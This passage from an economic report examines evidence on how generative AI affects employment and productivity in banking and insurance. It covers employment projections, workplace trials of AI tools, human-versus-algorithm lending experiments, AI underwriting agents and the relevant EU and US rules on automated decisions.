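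The projections amount to a moderate version of the claim that AI will redesign jobs. Jobs processing other people's documents are projected to decline slowly, while jobs in analysis or sales hold steady or grow. Financial analysts are the most debatable case because they spend so much of their day reading, comparing and summarising. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, argued that people would still make the final decisions on long-term investments, but this leaves open how many analysts are needed to prepare those decisions.

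### A method built on the past

Forecasters at the Bureau of Labor Statistics assume that technology will improve at about its historical pace. They adjust cautiously for a new technology when they find convincing evidence, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Machovec and colleagues, who work on the projections, wrote that the methods are "not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change".

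They defend this caution with two examples. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving lorries to put drivers out of work, but the bureau didn't adjust its forecast, and the number of heavy-lorry drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The bureau did adjust its forecast for people who processed photographic film, because digital cameras were already replacing film. It projected that their employment would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014.

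The second example is less reassuring than it sounds, because film-processing jobs actually fell by 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800. The forecasters knew which technology was coming and which occupation it would affect, and they correctly expected jobs to fall, but the decline was nearly three times as large as they expected. Film processing is an extreme case because it was a small occupation with one main task, but insurance policy clerks are fairly similar.

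Caution has often served the bureau well. Its forecasters had a good understanding of what the machines could do, and their earlier errors on clerks and tellers came mostly from misjudging how firms and customers would respond.

Projections can also change quickly. Using information available in June 2024, the bureau expected the number of personal financial advisers to grow by 17.1 per cent between 2023 and 2033. It reasoned that ageing Americans would want human advice, and cited a survey in which only 5.9 per cent of robo-adviser users were in their sixties or older. Two years later it expected the number of advisers to grow by less than 3.5 per cent, the average for all occupations. AI may not explain all of the revision, since the bureau had also cut that average from 4.0 per cent. The projected fall in the number of claims adjusters hardly changed, from 4.4 per cent to 5 per cent, although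 AI had improved a great deal in the meantime.

Old exposure scores also influence which jobs the forecasters examine. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect, and then researched those. An occupation with a low exposure score in 2023 could therefore be left out of that research.

### Exposure scores against employment

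The fairest test of an exposure score is what happened to the jobs it flagged. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested two scores in this way for 2019 to 2024. One was Microsoft's, based on Copilot conversations, and the other was from Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimate, which put about 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. The researchers found both scores for 73 of the 80 occupations they wanted to compare.

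Occupations with high Microsoft scores gained jobs and pay over the five years. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high or moderate risk did worse on employment than low-risk ones, although pay rose in every group. Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure scores are more useful for identifying which jobs will change than for forecasting which will shrink.

This supports the redesign claim, but only for a short period. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so most of the five years came before firms could have used it, and the pandemic disrupted employment during that time. AI agents arrived later still. Many highly exposed occupations are professional ones that were already growing, and an average for a whole occupation can hide a fall in employment among its youngest workers.

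Newer figures look less reassuring. The Daily Herald, an American newspaper, reported on employment in 18 AI-exposed occupations in the year to May 2025. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast with the health sector, employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 per cent for the second year running, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Leaving out medical secretaries makes the result look worse. The occupations are also spread across the economy, so the figures show little about banks in particular.

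However, one of those occupations, customer service representatives, matters to every bank and insurer. Their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent, in that year, and the bureau projects a loss of 141,800 over the decade from 2025. If the fall continued at the same rate, it would reach the projected ten-year loss in about 13 months. It may slow down, though, and some of it may reflect work moved abroad or ordinary cost-cutting.

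## Experiments that gave staff AI tools

Experiments can measure the gains that exposure scores only estimate, but few have taken place inside commercial banks or insurers. The closest evidence comes from central banks, programmers at two financial companies, and customer service staff in other industries.

### Routine jobs and non-routine tasks

*A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) describes a field experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia. The researchers gave generative AI to randomly chosen employees and had staff do workplace tasks, including routine ones that follow set steps and non-routine ones that need judgement. Most participants worked better and faster with AI.

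AI helped more with non-routine tasks than with routine ones, yet employees in routine jobs improved more than their colleagues. Both findings can be true if people in routine jobs improve most on tasks they rarely do. In the invented example below, a clerk normally does the routine task and an analyst the non-routine one. The numbers are the value of a day's output, in points.

| | Routine task, no AI | Routine task, with AI | Non-routine task, no AI | Non-routine task, with AI |
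|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 16 | 17 | 12 | 23 |
| Analyst | 20 | 21 | 20 | 24 |

Before AI, the usual arrangement produces 16 + 20 = 36 points a day, and swapping the two workers' tasks would produce only 32. If the bank introduces AI but doesn't change who does which task, output rises to 17 + 24 = 41. AI adds one point a day to the clerk's output at the routine task but would add 11 at the other. If the two workers also swap tasks, output rises to 23 + 21 = 44, 7.3 per cent more than 41.

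The swap helps because AI cut the analyst's lead at non-routine work from 8 points to 1 but left the lead at routine work at 4. The example reproduces the 7.3 per cent gain that Marsal and Perkowski found when they simulated a better assignment of tasks to the central bank's staff.

The bank did not reassign anyone, so the 7.3 per cent is a forecast. It also depends on whether the tasks can be separated, and an analyst might resent a day of forms. The clerk would do work that used to need an analyst, which in Autor and Thompson's theory lets more people qualify for that work and lowers the analyst's pay. The bank could use the gain to produce 7.3 per cent more with the same staff or the same amount with 6.8 per cent fewer, so the simulation does not show how many jobs would survive the redesign.

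Less skilled employees improved most in quality, while more skilled employees improved most in speed. Only the gain in speed directly frees hours, so a bank trying to cut costs might save the most among its better-paid staff.

*Generative AI as Routine-Biased Technical Change?* (2025), the abstract for a seminar at the Czech National Bank, presents the results as support for the theory that technology helps people with non-routine tasks and replaces them in routine ones. The experiment tests the first half of that theory better than the second, because it measured how much AI helped a person with a routine task, whereas a bank might give the whole task to software. A small gain on routine tasks is therefore not evidence that routine jobs are safe.

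### Reading insurers' reports

The Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises insurers, used their documents in an experiment on its own staff. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports on 143 volunteers, about 7 per cent of the bank's employees. Each volunteer chose a document task or a data task and took a test without AI. The researchers then gave a randomly selected half of them a tool that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

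The document group answered questions about insurers' solvency reports, in which companies describe their financial health. With AI they took 33 minutes on average instead of 50, or 34 per cent less time. Independent graders, who did not know who had used AI, scored the answers written with AI 17 per cent higher. Adjusting for the volunteers' backgrounds and earlier test scores reduces the gain in quality to about 12 per cent.

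The data group analysed a large insurance dataset. Volunteers with AI scored 32.3 out of 40 and saved no time, while those who had only a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables scored 36.5.

Even within the document task, AI helped most when one section of the report contained the whole answer. It helped least when a good answer had to combine information from throughout the document, which is closer to what an adjuster does with a disputed claim. The finding that AI was weak at data analysis is probably out of date, since current AI agents can open a spreadsheet, write the calculation and run it. AI has probably also improved at combining scattered information.

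The volunteers needed no background in insurance, so an experienced supervisor who knows where to look in a solvency report might save less than 17 minutes. The volunteers also timed themselves. The average score of those who had done worst in the first test rose from 1.38 to 2.12. Scores in the better half fell between the two tests, probably because the second was longer and harder, but they fell less with AI than without it.

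### Programmers at Ant Group and ANZ

Financial companies employ many programmers, and coding was one of the first office tasks that AI did well. In September 2023 Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the Alipay payment app, introduced its own coding model, CodeFuse, in two departments. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements paper, compared 335 programmers in those departments with 884 in other departments who had not heard about the tool.

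Over 12 weeks, the programmers with CodeFuse increased their output, measured in lines of code, by 55 per cent relative to the others. CodeFuse wrote about a third of the additional lines, and the researchers think the rest came from time the programmers saved. Programmers with a year or less of experience increased their output by 67 per cent, while the gain among those with more experience was too small to distinguish from chance. Programmers with over five years' experience asked CodeFuse for help about half as often as those with under two, although all experience groups accepted between 15 and 20 per cent of its suggestions.

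Ant did not choose the programmers at random, so the researchers matched each user to programmers with similar earlier output, grade and experience. Matching cannot correct for differences such as a deadline that fell in only one department. The raw figures give some reason to worry about this, because output rose by about a third in one group and fell by about a fifth in the other, and the researchers attribute the fall to a public holiday that both groups presumably had. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, because a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting some.

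*The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that the Australian bank ran with more than 100 engineers in June and July 2023. Half of them solved six Python puzzles with Copilot while the other half did so without it, and the groups swapped the following week. The average time per puzzle was 17.86 minutes with Copilot and 30.98 without, a reduction of 42 per cent. Code written with Copilot passed more tests, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial produced too little data to judge security.

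The ANZ engineers reported their own times, and the analysis excluded 22 failed attempts. Without Copilot, beginners reported taking 20 minutes a puzzle and advanced programmers 40. This odd result suggests that the times partly reflect who finished which puzzles. The puzzles were also self-contained, while a bank's engineers spend much of their time on old systems that they have to understand before they can change anything.

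ANZ's later results were less impressive than the earlier 42 per cent. Benefits varied between teams once Copilot spread beyond its first enthusiastic users, and the bank had not settled on a way to measure the tool's overall value, according to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*. By early 2025 ANZ had 3,200 engineers on Copilot, and AI had written 11.5 per cent of the bank's code over the previous six months.

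Studies outside finance disagree about which programmers gain most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26 per cent more tasks with an AI assistant, with larger gains for the less experienced. It also cites a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. At Ant, "experienced" meant anything over a year, so its results provide little evidence about veterans.

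### Customer service

Banks and insurers run large call centres, but the best trials of AI in customer service come from a software company and an online marketplace. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents at a large American business software company. The company introduced an assistant built on an OpenAI model in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which agents could ignore.

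Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices gained about 30 per cent or more, while the most skilled agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. In the 2023 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Some of the gain came from learning, because agents who had used the assistant still performed better than they originally had when it broke down. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit.

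Better retention is good for the agents but reduces hiring, because a call centre that loses fewer people needs fewer recruits to keep the same number of staff.

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomised access to its assistant, so its trial gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, returns and delivery problems by text chat. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half had an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution.

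The assistant reduced the time to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1 per cent. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds of a chat that lasted almost eight minutes, so even a large improvement there saves little time. Agents also used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Using them in every chat would shorten chats by an estimated 4.1 per cent.

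Customers gave ratings 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale but came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer had not changed. Agents with the assistant could explain the refund policy sooner and more politely but could not approve a refund that the policy ruled out. Bank call centres work under similar limits.

Repeat contacts matter more for staffing than the length of each chat. At Alibaba, 38 per cent of chats led to another within three days. If every chat has the same chance of a repeat, each problem takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 1.61 chats. Cutting the rate to 28 per cent would reduce that to 1.39 chats, which is 14 per cent less work. Giving agents, or an AI system, more authority to settle problems could save far more labour than helping agents type faster.

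The effects varied widely between agents. Customer ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had been rated lowest and fell by 0.28 for the fifth who had been rated highest. Customers of the top-rated agents also came back slightly more often. Agents handle two or three chats at once. After using the assistant, the best agents began to spend more time in other customers' chats, which left the first customer waiting. The averages in most trials could hide similar losses.

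### Tools that help and systems that replace

In all these trials a person did the work with AI's help, so they measure augmentation. No trial randomly assigned call centres to run without people. At Alibaba, a chatbot dealt with customers first and passed on those it could not satisfy. The company was automating some of its customer service and augmenting the rest, but the trial covered only the chats that reached a person, so it could detect only the effect of augmentation.

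A few results do hint at automation. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem by reading several documents and answering an email from a boss. Some of them had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, better-educated participants outscored the others by 0.55 standard deviations, and AI cut the gap to 0.14. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well at the task whether or not they put in much effort, but effort mattered afterwards, when they had to answer questions without AI.

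An employer could conclude from this that someone without a degree can now do work that used to require one, which would help many bank tellers. But if the answer is good whether or not the employee tries, the employer may also wonder what the employee adds. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that some of the gains in earlier experiments came from workers who submitted the AI's answer unchanged.

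More than 70 per cent of the reviewed experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and most tested OpenAI models. The trials described here lasted between an hour and a few months, and the newest model in any of them was GPT-4.1. None tested agents that carry out a whole sequence of steps. This suggests that the trials understate what AI can now do.

Other features push the results up, since volunteers tend to be keen on the technology and researchers choose tasks that suit it. But comparison groups may already be using AI, which makes the measured gain too small. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on a six-month trial of Microsoft's office assistant with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, and acknowledges that workers in both groups could also use ChatGPT. This problem gets worse every year, and it may soon be hard to find office workers for a comparison group that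 doesn't use AI.

### What the firm does with the saved time

Converting a measured gain per worker into a number of jobs requires further assumptions. The table shows how many of every 100 staff each employer would need to do the same amount of work if the tested task filled the whole working day and the employer used the entire gain to cut jobs.

| Staff and task | AI tool | Measured effect | Staff needed per 100 |
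|---|---|---|---|
| ANZ engineers, puzzles | GitHub Copilot, 2023 | 42% less time | 58 |
| Ant Group programmers | CodeFuse, 2023 | 55% more lines of code | 65 |
| Irish central bank, documents | GPT-4o | 34% less time | 66 |
| Irish central bank, data | GPT-4o | No time saved, lower scores | 100 |
| Software company's support agents | Assistant built on a GPT model | 15% more problems solved an hour | 87 |
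| Alibaba's support agents | Qwen-based assistant, 2024 | 1.1% shorter chats | 99 |

The last column is not a forecast. If the software company's customers had a long queue of unsolved problems, it could keep all 100 agents and solve 15 per cent more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have measured the same 15 per cent gain in productivity if it had dismissed 13 agents instead. They say that their data do not show wages or the overall demand for labour, and that firms might respond by hiring more novices, simplifying the job or building AI that replaces less skilled workers.

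How much work is waiting depends on demand, which differs between the jobs in the table. Most banks have more software projects than their engineers can finish, so faster coding could mean more software. A call centre that already answers every call has no extra calls to take. The 42 per cent figure at ANZ and the 15 per cent figure at the software company don't measure this demand.

Saved time also has to add up to whole jobs before a firm can cut any. Suppose a bank engineer writes code for 30 per cent of a 40-hour week and AI reduces that time by 42 per cent. The engineer gains about five hours a week, perhaps 20 minutes at a time. Eight such engineers together save the hours of one full-time job, but none of their jobs has disappeared. To use those hours, managers would have to redesign the jobs by moving work between the engineers, and the result could be eight engineers doing more or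 seven doing the same amount. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that traditional companies often change little about how they organise work even when individuals become more productive. In that case the saved time goes to longer checks, unrecorded breaks or finishing earlier, and jobs are neither redesigned nor eliminated.

The AEA RCT Registry's *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) describes a trial under way at the Spanish bank BBVA. It covers more than 700 relationship managers, who each look after a set of clients, in about 300 branches in Spain and Mexico. All of them have AI tools, and managers in half the branches get a three-hour course on using them. The researchers will record how long paperwork such as client risk profiles takes and how many calls, meetings and visits each manager makes. If the trained managers finish the paperwork sooner and see more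 clients, the saved time went into service. Because both groups have AI, the trial measures the value of the training, not of AI itself.

*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a larger BBVA trial involving researchers from OpenAI and about 10,000 employees. The trial tests whether short courses and reminder emails get staff to use AI more. Its main outcome is the number of messages they send to OpenAI's tools.

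The trial most relevant to lending staff is at a commercial bank in Uganda. Loan officers in 40 branches get an AI tool that draws on the bank's policies and past cases to support their credit analysis, while officers in 40 similar branches work as before. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South* (Castro, 2026) lists the officers' productivity and the performance of their loans as the main outcomes, so it can show whether faster analysis leads to more lending or worse lending. *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* (Castro, 2026) will use the same branches to study whether officers still turn to colleagues and supervisors for help, which is how beginners have usually learned the job. The trial runs until the end of 2027. Neither bank's trials list headcount among their outcomes.

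## Loan, insurance and investment decisions: people, algorithms and both together

The trials of AI tools measured how fast staff worked and how highly graders rated their answers. Loan decisions can be tested more objectively, because the borrower eventually repays or defaults. Researchers can also compare decisions made by people alone, by models alone, and by people who have seen a model's recommendation.

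A bank loses money by removing people who improve its decisions. Where people don't improve decisions, the main reason to keep them is that customers or regulators want a person to be responsible.

### Models against people

One of the ten largest American car lenders launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and ran it beside its human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that the firm randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships to the system or a human underwriter. Of these applications, 140,000 became loans.

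The system's loans earned a profit of about 29.1 per cent, against 26.4 per cent for loans that people underwrote, a relative increase of 10.2 per cent. The default rate on the system's loans was 1.6 percentage points (6.8 per cent) lower, which implies that about 23.5 per cent of the human-underwritten loans defaulted. The system also charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

The higher interest rate explains some of the extra profit. Lenders compete for these loans, so a firm that charges more may win fewer of them and may not earn more in total, even if it earns more on each loan. The lower default rate is harder to dismiss, since higher interest usually makes a loan harder to repay.

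In the published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025), people and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the system on riskier and more complex ones. A complex loan here is one where default is hard to predict, for example because the applicant has a short credit history or a low income. Supporters of human review tend to expect people to do best on difficult cases, but an underwriter who knows only what is in such an applicant's file has no obvious advantage over software that reads the same file.

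Liu compared loan officers' decisions with a machine-learning rule, using more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The rule did better. According to Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2025), Liu found that part of the gap arose because officers used fewer pieces of the recorded data and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

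Stock analysts came closer to matching an algorithm. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained an "AI analyst" on company filings, industry data and economic indicators, but not on human analysts' forecasts. Its predictions of share prices 12 months ahead were more accurate than those of professional analysts in 55.9 per cent of cases between 2001 and 2018, where 50 per cent would mean neither did better. About 69 per cent of the analysts' shortfall came from predictable biases, such as excessive optimism, that software could detect and remove.

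The car-loan trial has the clearest implications for jobs. If we assume, for illustration, that an underwriter spends ten minutes on each application, the million applications that went to the system would have taken about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 93 people. The lender could have saved that labour and made better loans.

### What people know and the model does not

The best argument for keeping people in these decisions is that they have soft information (knowledge about a customer that is hard to record as data, such as a loan officer's impression of a business owner). In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the value of this information with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

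At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider that started at the model's recommended limit. Suppliers could move it up or down to reflect private knowledge of the customer. Neither half knew about the experiment. The suppliers without a slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the trial compared more human discretion with less.

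The suppliers with the slider used it, and the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended widened by about 18 percentage points more than in the other group. Their total lending did not change, because they balanced many small cuts against fewer, larger increases. Late payments then fell 13 per cent more among their customers, and fewer debts went to collection agencies.

Nearly all the improvement was for private firms that published no accounts and had no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, suppliers without the slider did just as well. The private knowledge could be very personal. One supplier had noted that a customer promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go".

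This is good evidence that soft information has value, and also that the amount of it can shrink. When a business goes online, some of what only its suppliers knew becomes data. The model in the trial dates from 2017, and today's AI systems can also read emails, call notes and comments like the one about the 45 days, if somebody writes them down.

The trial followed payments for only two months, so it provides little evidence about loans that run for years. Costello and colleagues also chose which groups of borrowers to compare after the experiment had begun, although a separate statistical method identified similar groups.

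In the published study by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), stock analysts beat an AI model when institutional knowledge mattered most, for instance at companies in financial distress or with valuable patents and brands. The model did better where public information was plentiful and clear. After new data sources appeared, such as satellite images of shop car parks, analysts caught up with the model if their employers had hired people with AI skills.

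Banks collect soft information over years of dealing with the same firm. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) examines what happened to those relationships when Italian banks began using AI to score borrowers. It covers 124 banks and about 170,000 firms in 2019 and 2020. Only 9 of the banks used AI scoring at the start and 14 at the end, but these were large and accounted for more than a third of the lending. Every firm borrowed from at least two banks, so the researchers could compare how different lenders treated the same firm.

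In 2019, banks without AI scoring charged their long-standing customers more and expanded their credit less, probably because those customers would have found it hard to persuade another bank that they were safe to lend to. Banks with AI scoring did this less, and credit from them grew at least 1.2 per cent more for a relationship of the same length.

The comparison reversed during the pandemic. In 2020, banks without AI scoring lent more to their long-standing customers and charged them lower interest rates, while banks with AI scoring hardly changed their behaviour. Firms with much longer banking relationships increased their term loans by about 5 per cent, but by only 2 per cent if a bank with AI scoring supplied half of their credit.

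AI scoring seems to have replaced part of what a lending relationship does, with better results in ordinary years and worse results in a crisis. However, the banks were not chosen at random, and the researchers measured the length of each relationship, which is only a rough guide to what a loan officer knows. They did not measure how many loan officers the banks employed.

### When overruling the model loses money

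Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that has tried all three arrangements. From 2016 to 2020 its loan officers assessed small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023 an AI system decided every application alone. Then regulators capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the likely losses on their loans. It turned down so many of them that the company stopped growing. The company hired new loan officers to make the final decisions.

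The system now uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer reads its report, spends about half an hour talking online with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and then decides. The table compares the system's recommendations with the officers' decisions on loans approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | System's recommendation | Loan officer's decision |
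|---|---|---|
| Credit line (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers did slightly better than the system on 52 per cent of loans, but their average was lower because some of their decisions cost more than a quarter of the amount lent.

But the system would have refused 61 per cent of these loans. Chen and colleagues estimated its profit on them as if the company had lent anyway, on the terms the system suggested. They also assumed that borrowers would have repaid just as reliably at the system's higher rate, which favours the system. The comparison is therefore mostly about the size and price of the loans, and it leaves out the officers' main contribution, finding more people to lend to.

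The researchers found that officers did better when their written comments contained soft information, such as a son's willingness to help pay his father's interest or an explanation for a lawsuit. The strongest of these signals was associated with extra profit of about 0.9 per cent of the loan.

Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. They did slightly worse in the half-hour before dinner.

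The officer's contribution fell most when applications were complicated. It dropped by up to 1.4 per cent of the loan if the borrower already had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer did not know. Measures of complexity and tiredness together explained more than three times as much of the variation in results as soft information did.

In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it assessed its officers. Soft information then became more valuable, and most of the harm from targets and personal connections shrank. But complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

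Underwriters at an American car lender had a similar problem with incentives. The lender restricted loans above 125 per cent of the car's value for high-risk borrowers. Underwriters wanted to win the bid and used the limit as a guide to how much they could lend, so they approved a suspicious number of loans just below it, at lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate on such loans was 8 percentage points lower when the system had underwritten them.

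In Costello and colleagues' experiment, suppliers with the slider did worse than the others on customers that several suppliers were competing for. This may have been deliberate, because their total orders also grew much faster. The model was designed only to avoid late payment, while a supplier might accept a few late payments in return for a bigger customer. An override that looks like a mistake by the model's measure can therefore make business sense, which is one reason for a person to set the model's objective.

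Loan officers can also make mistakes by accepting an AI's recommendations too readily. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the recommendations. Questioning takes time, so a bank that wants this benefit cannot get the full saving in labour.

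### How many people the judgement needs

The Chinese company's officers approved 28,137 loans in 2024, an average of 792 each, which implies about 36 officers. Each approved roughly three loans a working day and also dealt with the refusals. This is an example of judgement creating jobs after full automation, because the officers approved loans that the system would have rejected, but it created few jobs for so many loans.

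Banks could cut costs further by showing officers only the applications where they are likely to help. Suppose, for example, that 100 loan officers spend an hour on each application. If a model decides 80 per cent of applications alone, and the other 20 per cent are harder than average and take an hour and a half each, the bank needs only 30 officers. Those 30 have more interesting jobs, but the bank would have to receive more than three times as many applications to keep the other 70.

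Costello and colleagues found that extra discretion helped only with firms about which there was little public information, which suggests sending officers the cases where they can find out something the model does not have. The Chinese results suggest that looking complicated is not a good enough reason to send an application to an officer. A manager would send an officer an application from an unfamiliar industry, for example, but officers handled such applications badly.

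Another way to use human judgement with fewer people is to feed it into a model. Cao and colleagues added analysts' forecasts to their model's data, and the combined model beat the AI-only version 55.8 per cent of the time. It also avoided about a third of the AI's worst errors and three-quarters of the analysts'. The researchers concluded that AI would not displace analysts yet.

That conclusion goes further than the result. In the combined model, a person supplies one input and software makes the final forecast. Investors already get several forecasts for most large companies, and the test does not show how many the model needs. If two were nearly as useful as twenty, human judgement would still be valuable, but most of the analysts supplying it would be unnecessary. The gain in accuracy was also modest. The combined model beat 57.8 per cent of analysts' forecasts, according to IR Impact's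 *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), while the AI alone beat 55.9 per cent in the earlier draft.

### Insurance underwriting and claims

An insurer learns much later than a car lender whether it made a good decision, because a liability claim can arrive years after the policy began. In fraud detection, the insurer finds out whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it. If a model selects which claims to investigate, the results therefore don't show how much fraud it missed. Investigating a random sample of the remaining claims would correct this, though investigators would spend some of their time on legitimate claims.

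Sisodia proposes giving AI more authority when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and when somebody can check the result independently. By that standard, a small claim for a cracked windscreen is a good candidate for full automation, while a person should make decisions about a factory's liability cover, using AI for the analysis.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested a system of this second kind for business insurance. One AI agent reads the application, the inspection reports and the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation. A second agent looks for mistakes in the draft, the first agent revises it, and a human underwriter decides. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

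The researchers used 500 prepared cases for which experienced underwriters had already agreed the right answer. The first agent matched the experts 92 per cent of the time alone and 96 per cent of the time with the second agent's criticism. That criticism also reduced the number of bad risks the first agent would have accepted from 18 to 5. One restaurant's application stated that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The second agent caught this contradiction after the first had missed it. Neither fully recognised the significance of a daycare centre on another applicant's premises.

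Underwriters took two hours per case on average without AI. With the full system, a case took about half an hour, of which the underwriter spent five to ten minutes reviewing and adjusting the result. If the two hours were all hands-on work, between four and eight underwriters could handle the cases that now take 100. That is an upper limit on the saving, because Roy and Singh left out queues, exceptions and rework, and real applications are messier than prepared ones.

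Five to ten minutes may also be too short for a useful check. When the system is 96 per cent accurate, the reviewer sees 24 good recommendations for every bad one and soon has reason to stop looking closely. Roy and Singh acknowledge this risk and suggest regular audits of how often underwriters accept the system's advice.

The test is much weaker evidence than the car-loan trial. Roy and Singh tested a system they had designed, and they did not track any policies to see whether claims exceeded premiums. They counted the experts' answers as correct by definition, so the AI could match the underwriters but not outperform them. They also ruled out full automation by giving the system no way to issue a policy, so their results cannot show that a human decision is necessary.

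### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats two uses of AI in finance as high-risk: judging the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Fraud detection, loans to companies, and car and home insurance fall outside those two categories.

Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Banks and insurers that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a lender uses such a system in turning down an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the part it played. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

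The Act does not require a person to decide each application, but the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the GDPR allows such decisions because a contract requires them or the customer has agreed, the customer can still demand that a person review the case and can contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee simply follow the score.

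In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific main reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender can comply without having anyone review refusals, if the reasons it gives for the model's decisions are accurate.

Individual states regulate insurance, and many have adopted a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, issued in December 2023. Roy and Singh cite it for the principle that AI should inform human decisions and not replace them, but it is less strict than that. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems and match their controls to the risk for consumers. The extent of human involvement is one of several factors they should consider. Colorado passed a law in 2021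 against algorithms that discriminate unfairly, for instance by race, but it also leaves insurers free to automate.

California is stricter about health insurance. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional has been allowed to refuse, delay or cut treatment as medically unnecessary. The rule protects the jobs of people who review refusals, but insurers can still let software approve any number of requests, which reduces the number of cases that reach those reviewers.

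## Trust, advice and access to financial services

Regulators leave banks and insurers free to automate most decisions, so customers may do more than the law to keep people in finance jobs. Some customers may pay extra to deal with a person, and others may struggle to get a loan or deposit cash without one. Brookings predicts, on grounds of trust, that clients will resist decisions that a model makes alone. Customers' behavior is a better test of that argument than their answers to polls.

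### The adviser as a trusted doctor

People keep hiring professional fund managers even though the managers do worse than the market on average after fees. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites a shortfall of about 0.67 percentage points a year for American mutual funds. It also cites some studies that put the shortfall at 2 points once investors have paid the brokers and advisers who picked the funds.

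Gennaioli and colleagues explain this by comparing advisers to doctors. Patients know little about treatment and want a doctor they trust, even if a stranger with the same qualifications would prescribe the same thing. Many savers likewise know little about investing and are too nervous to buy shares alone, so they leave their money in the bank. A trusted adviser makes them less anxious about taking a risk that pays off on average.

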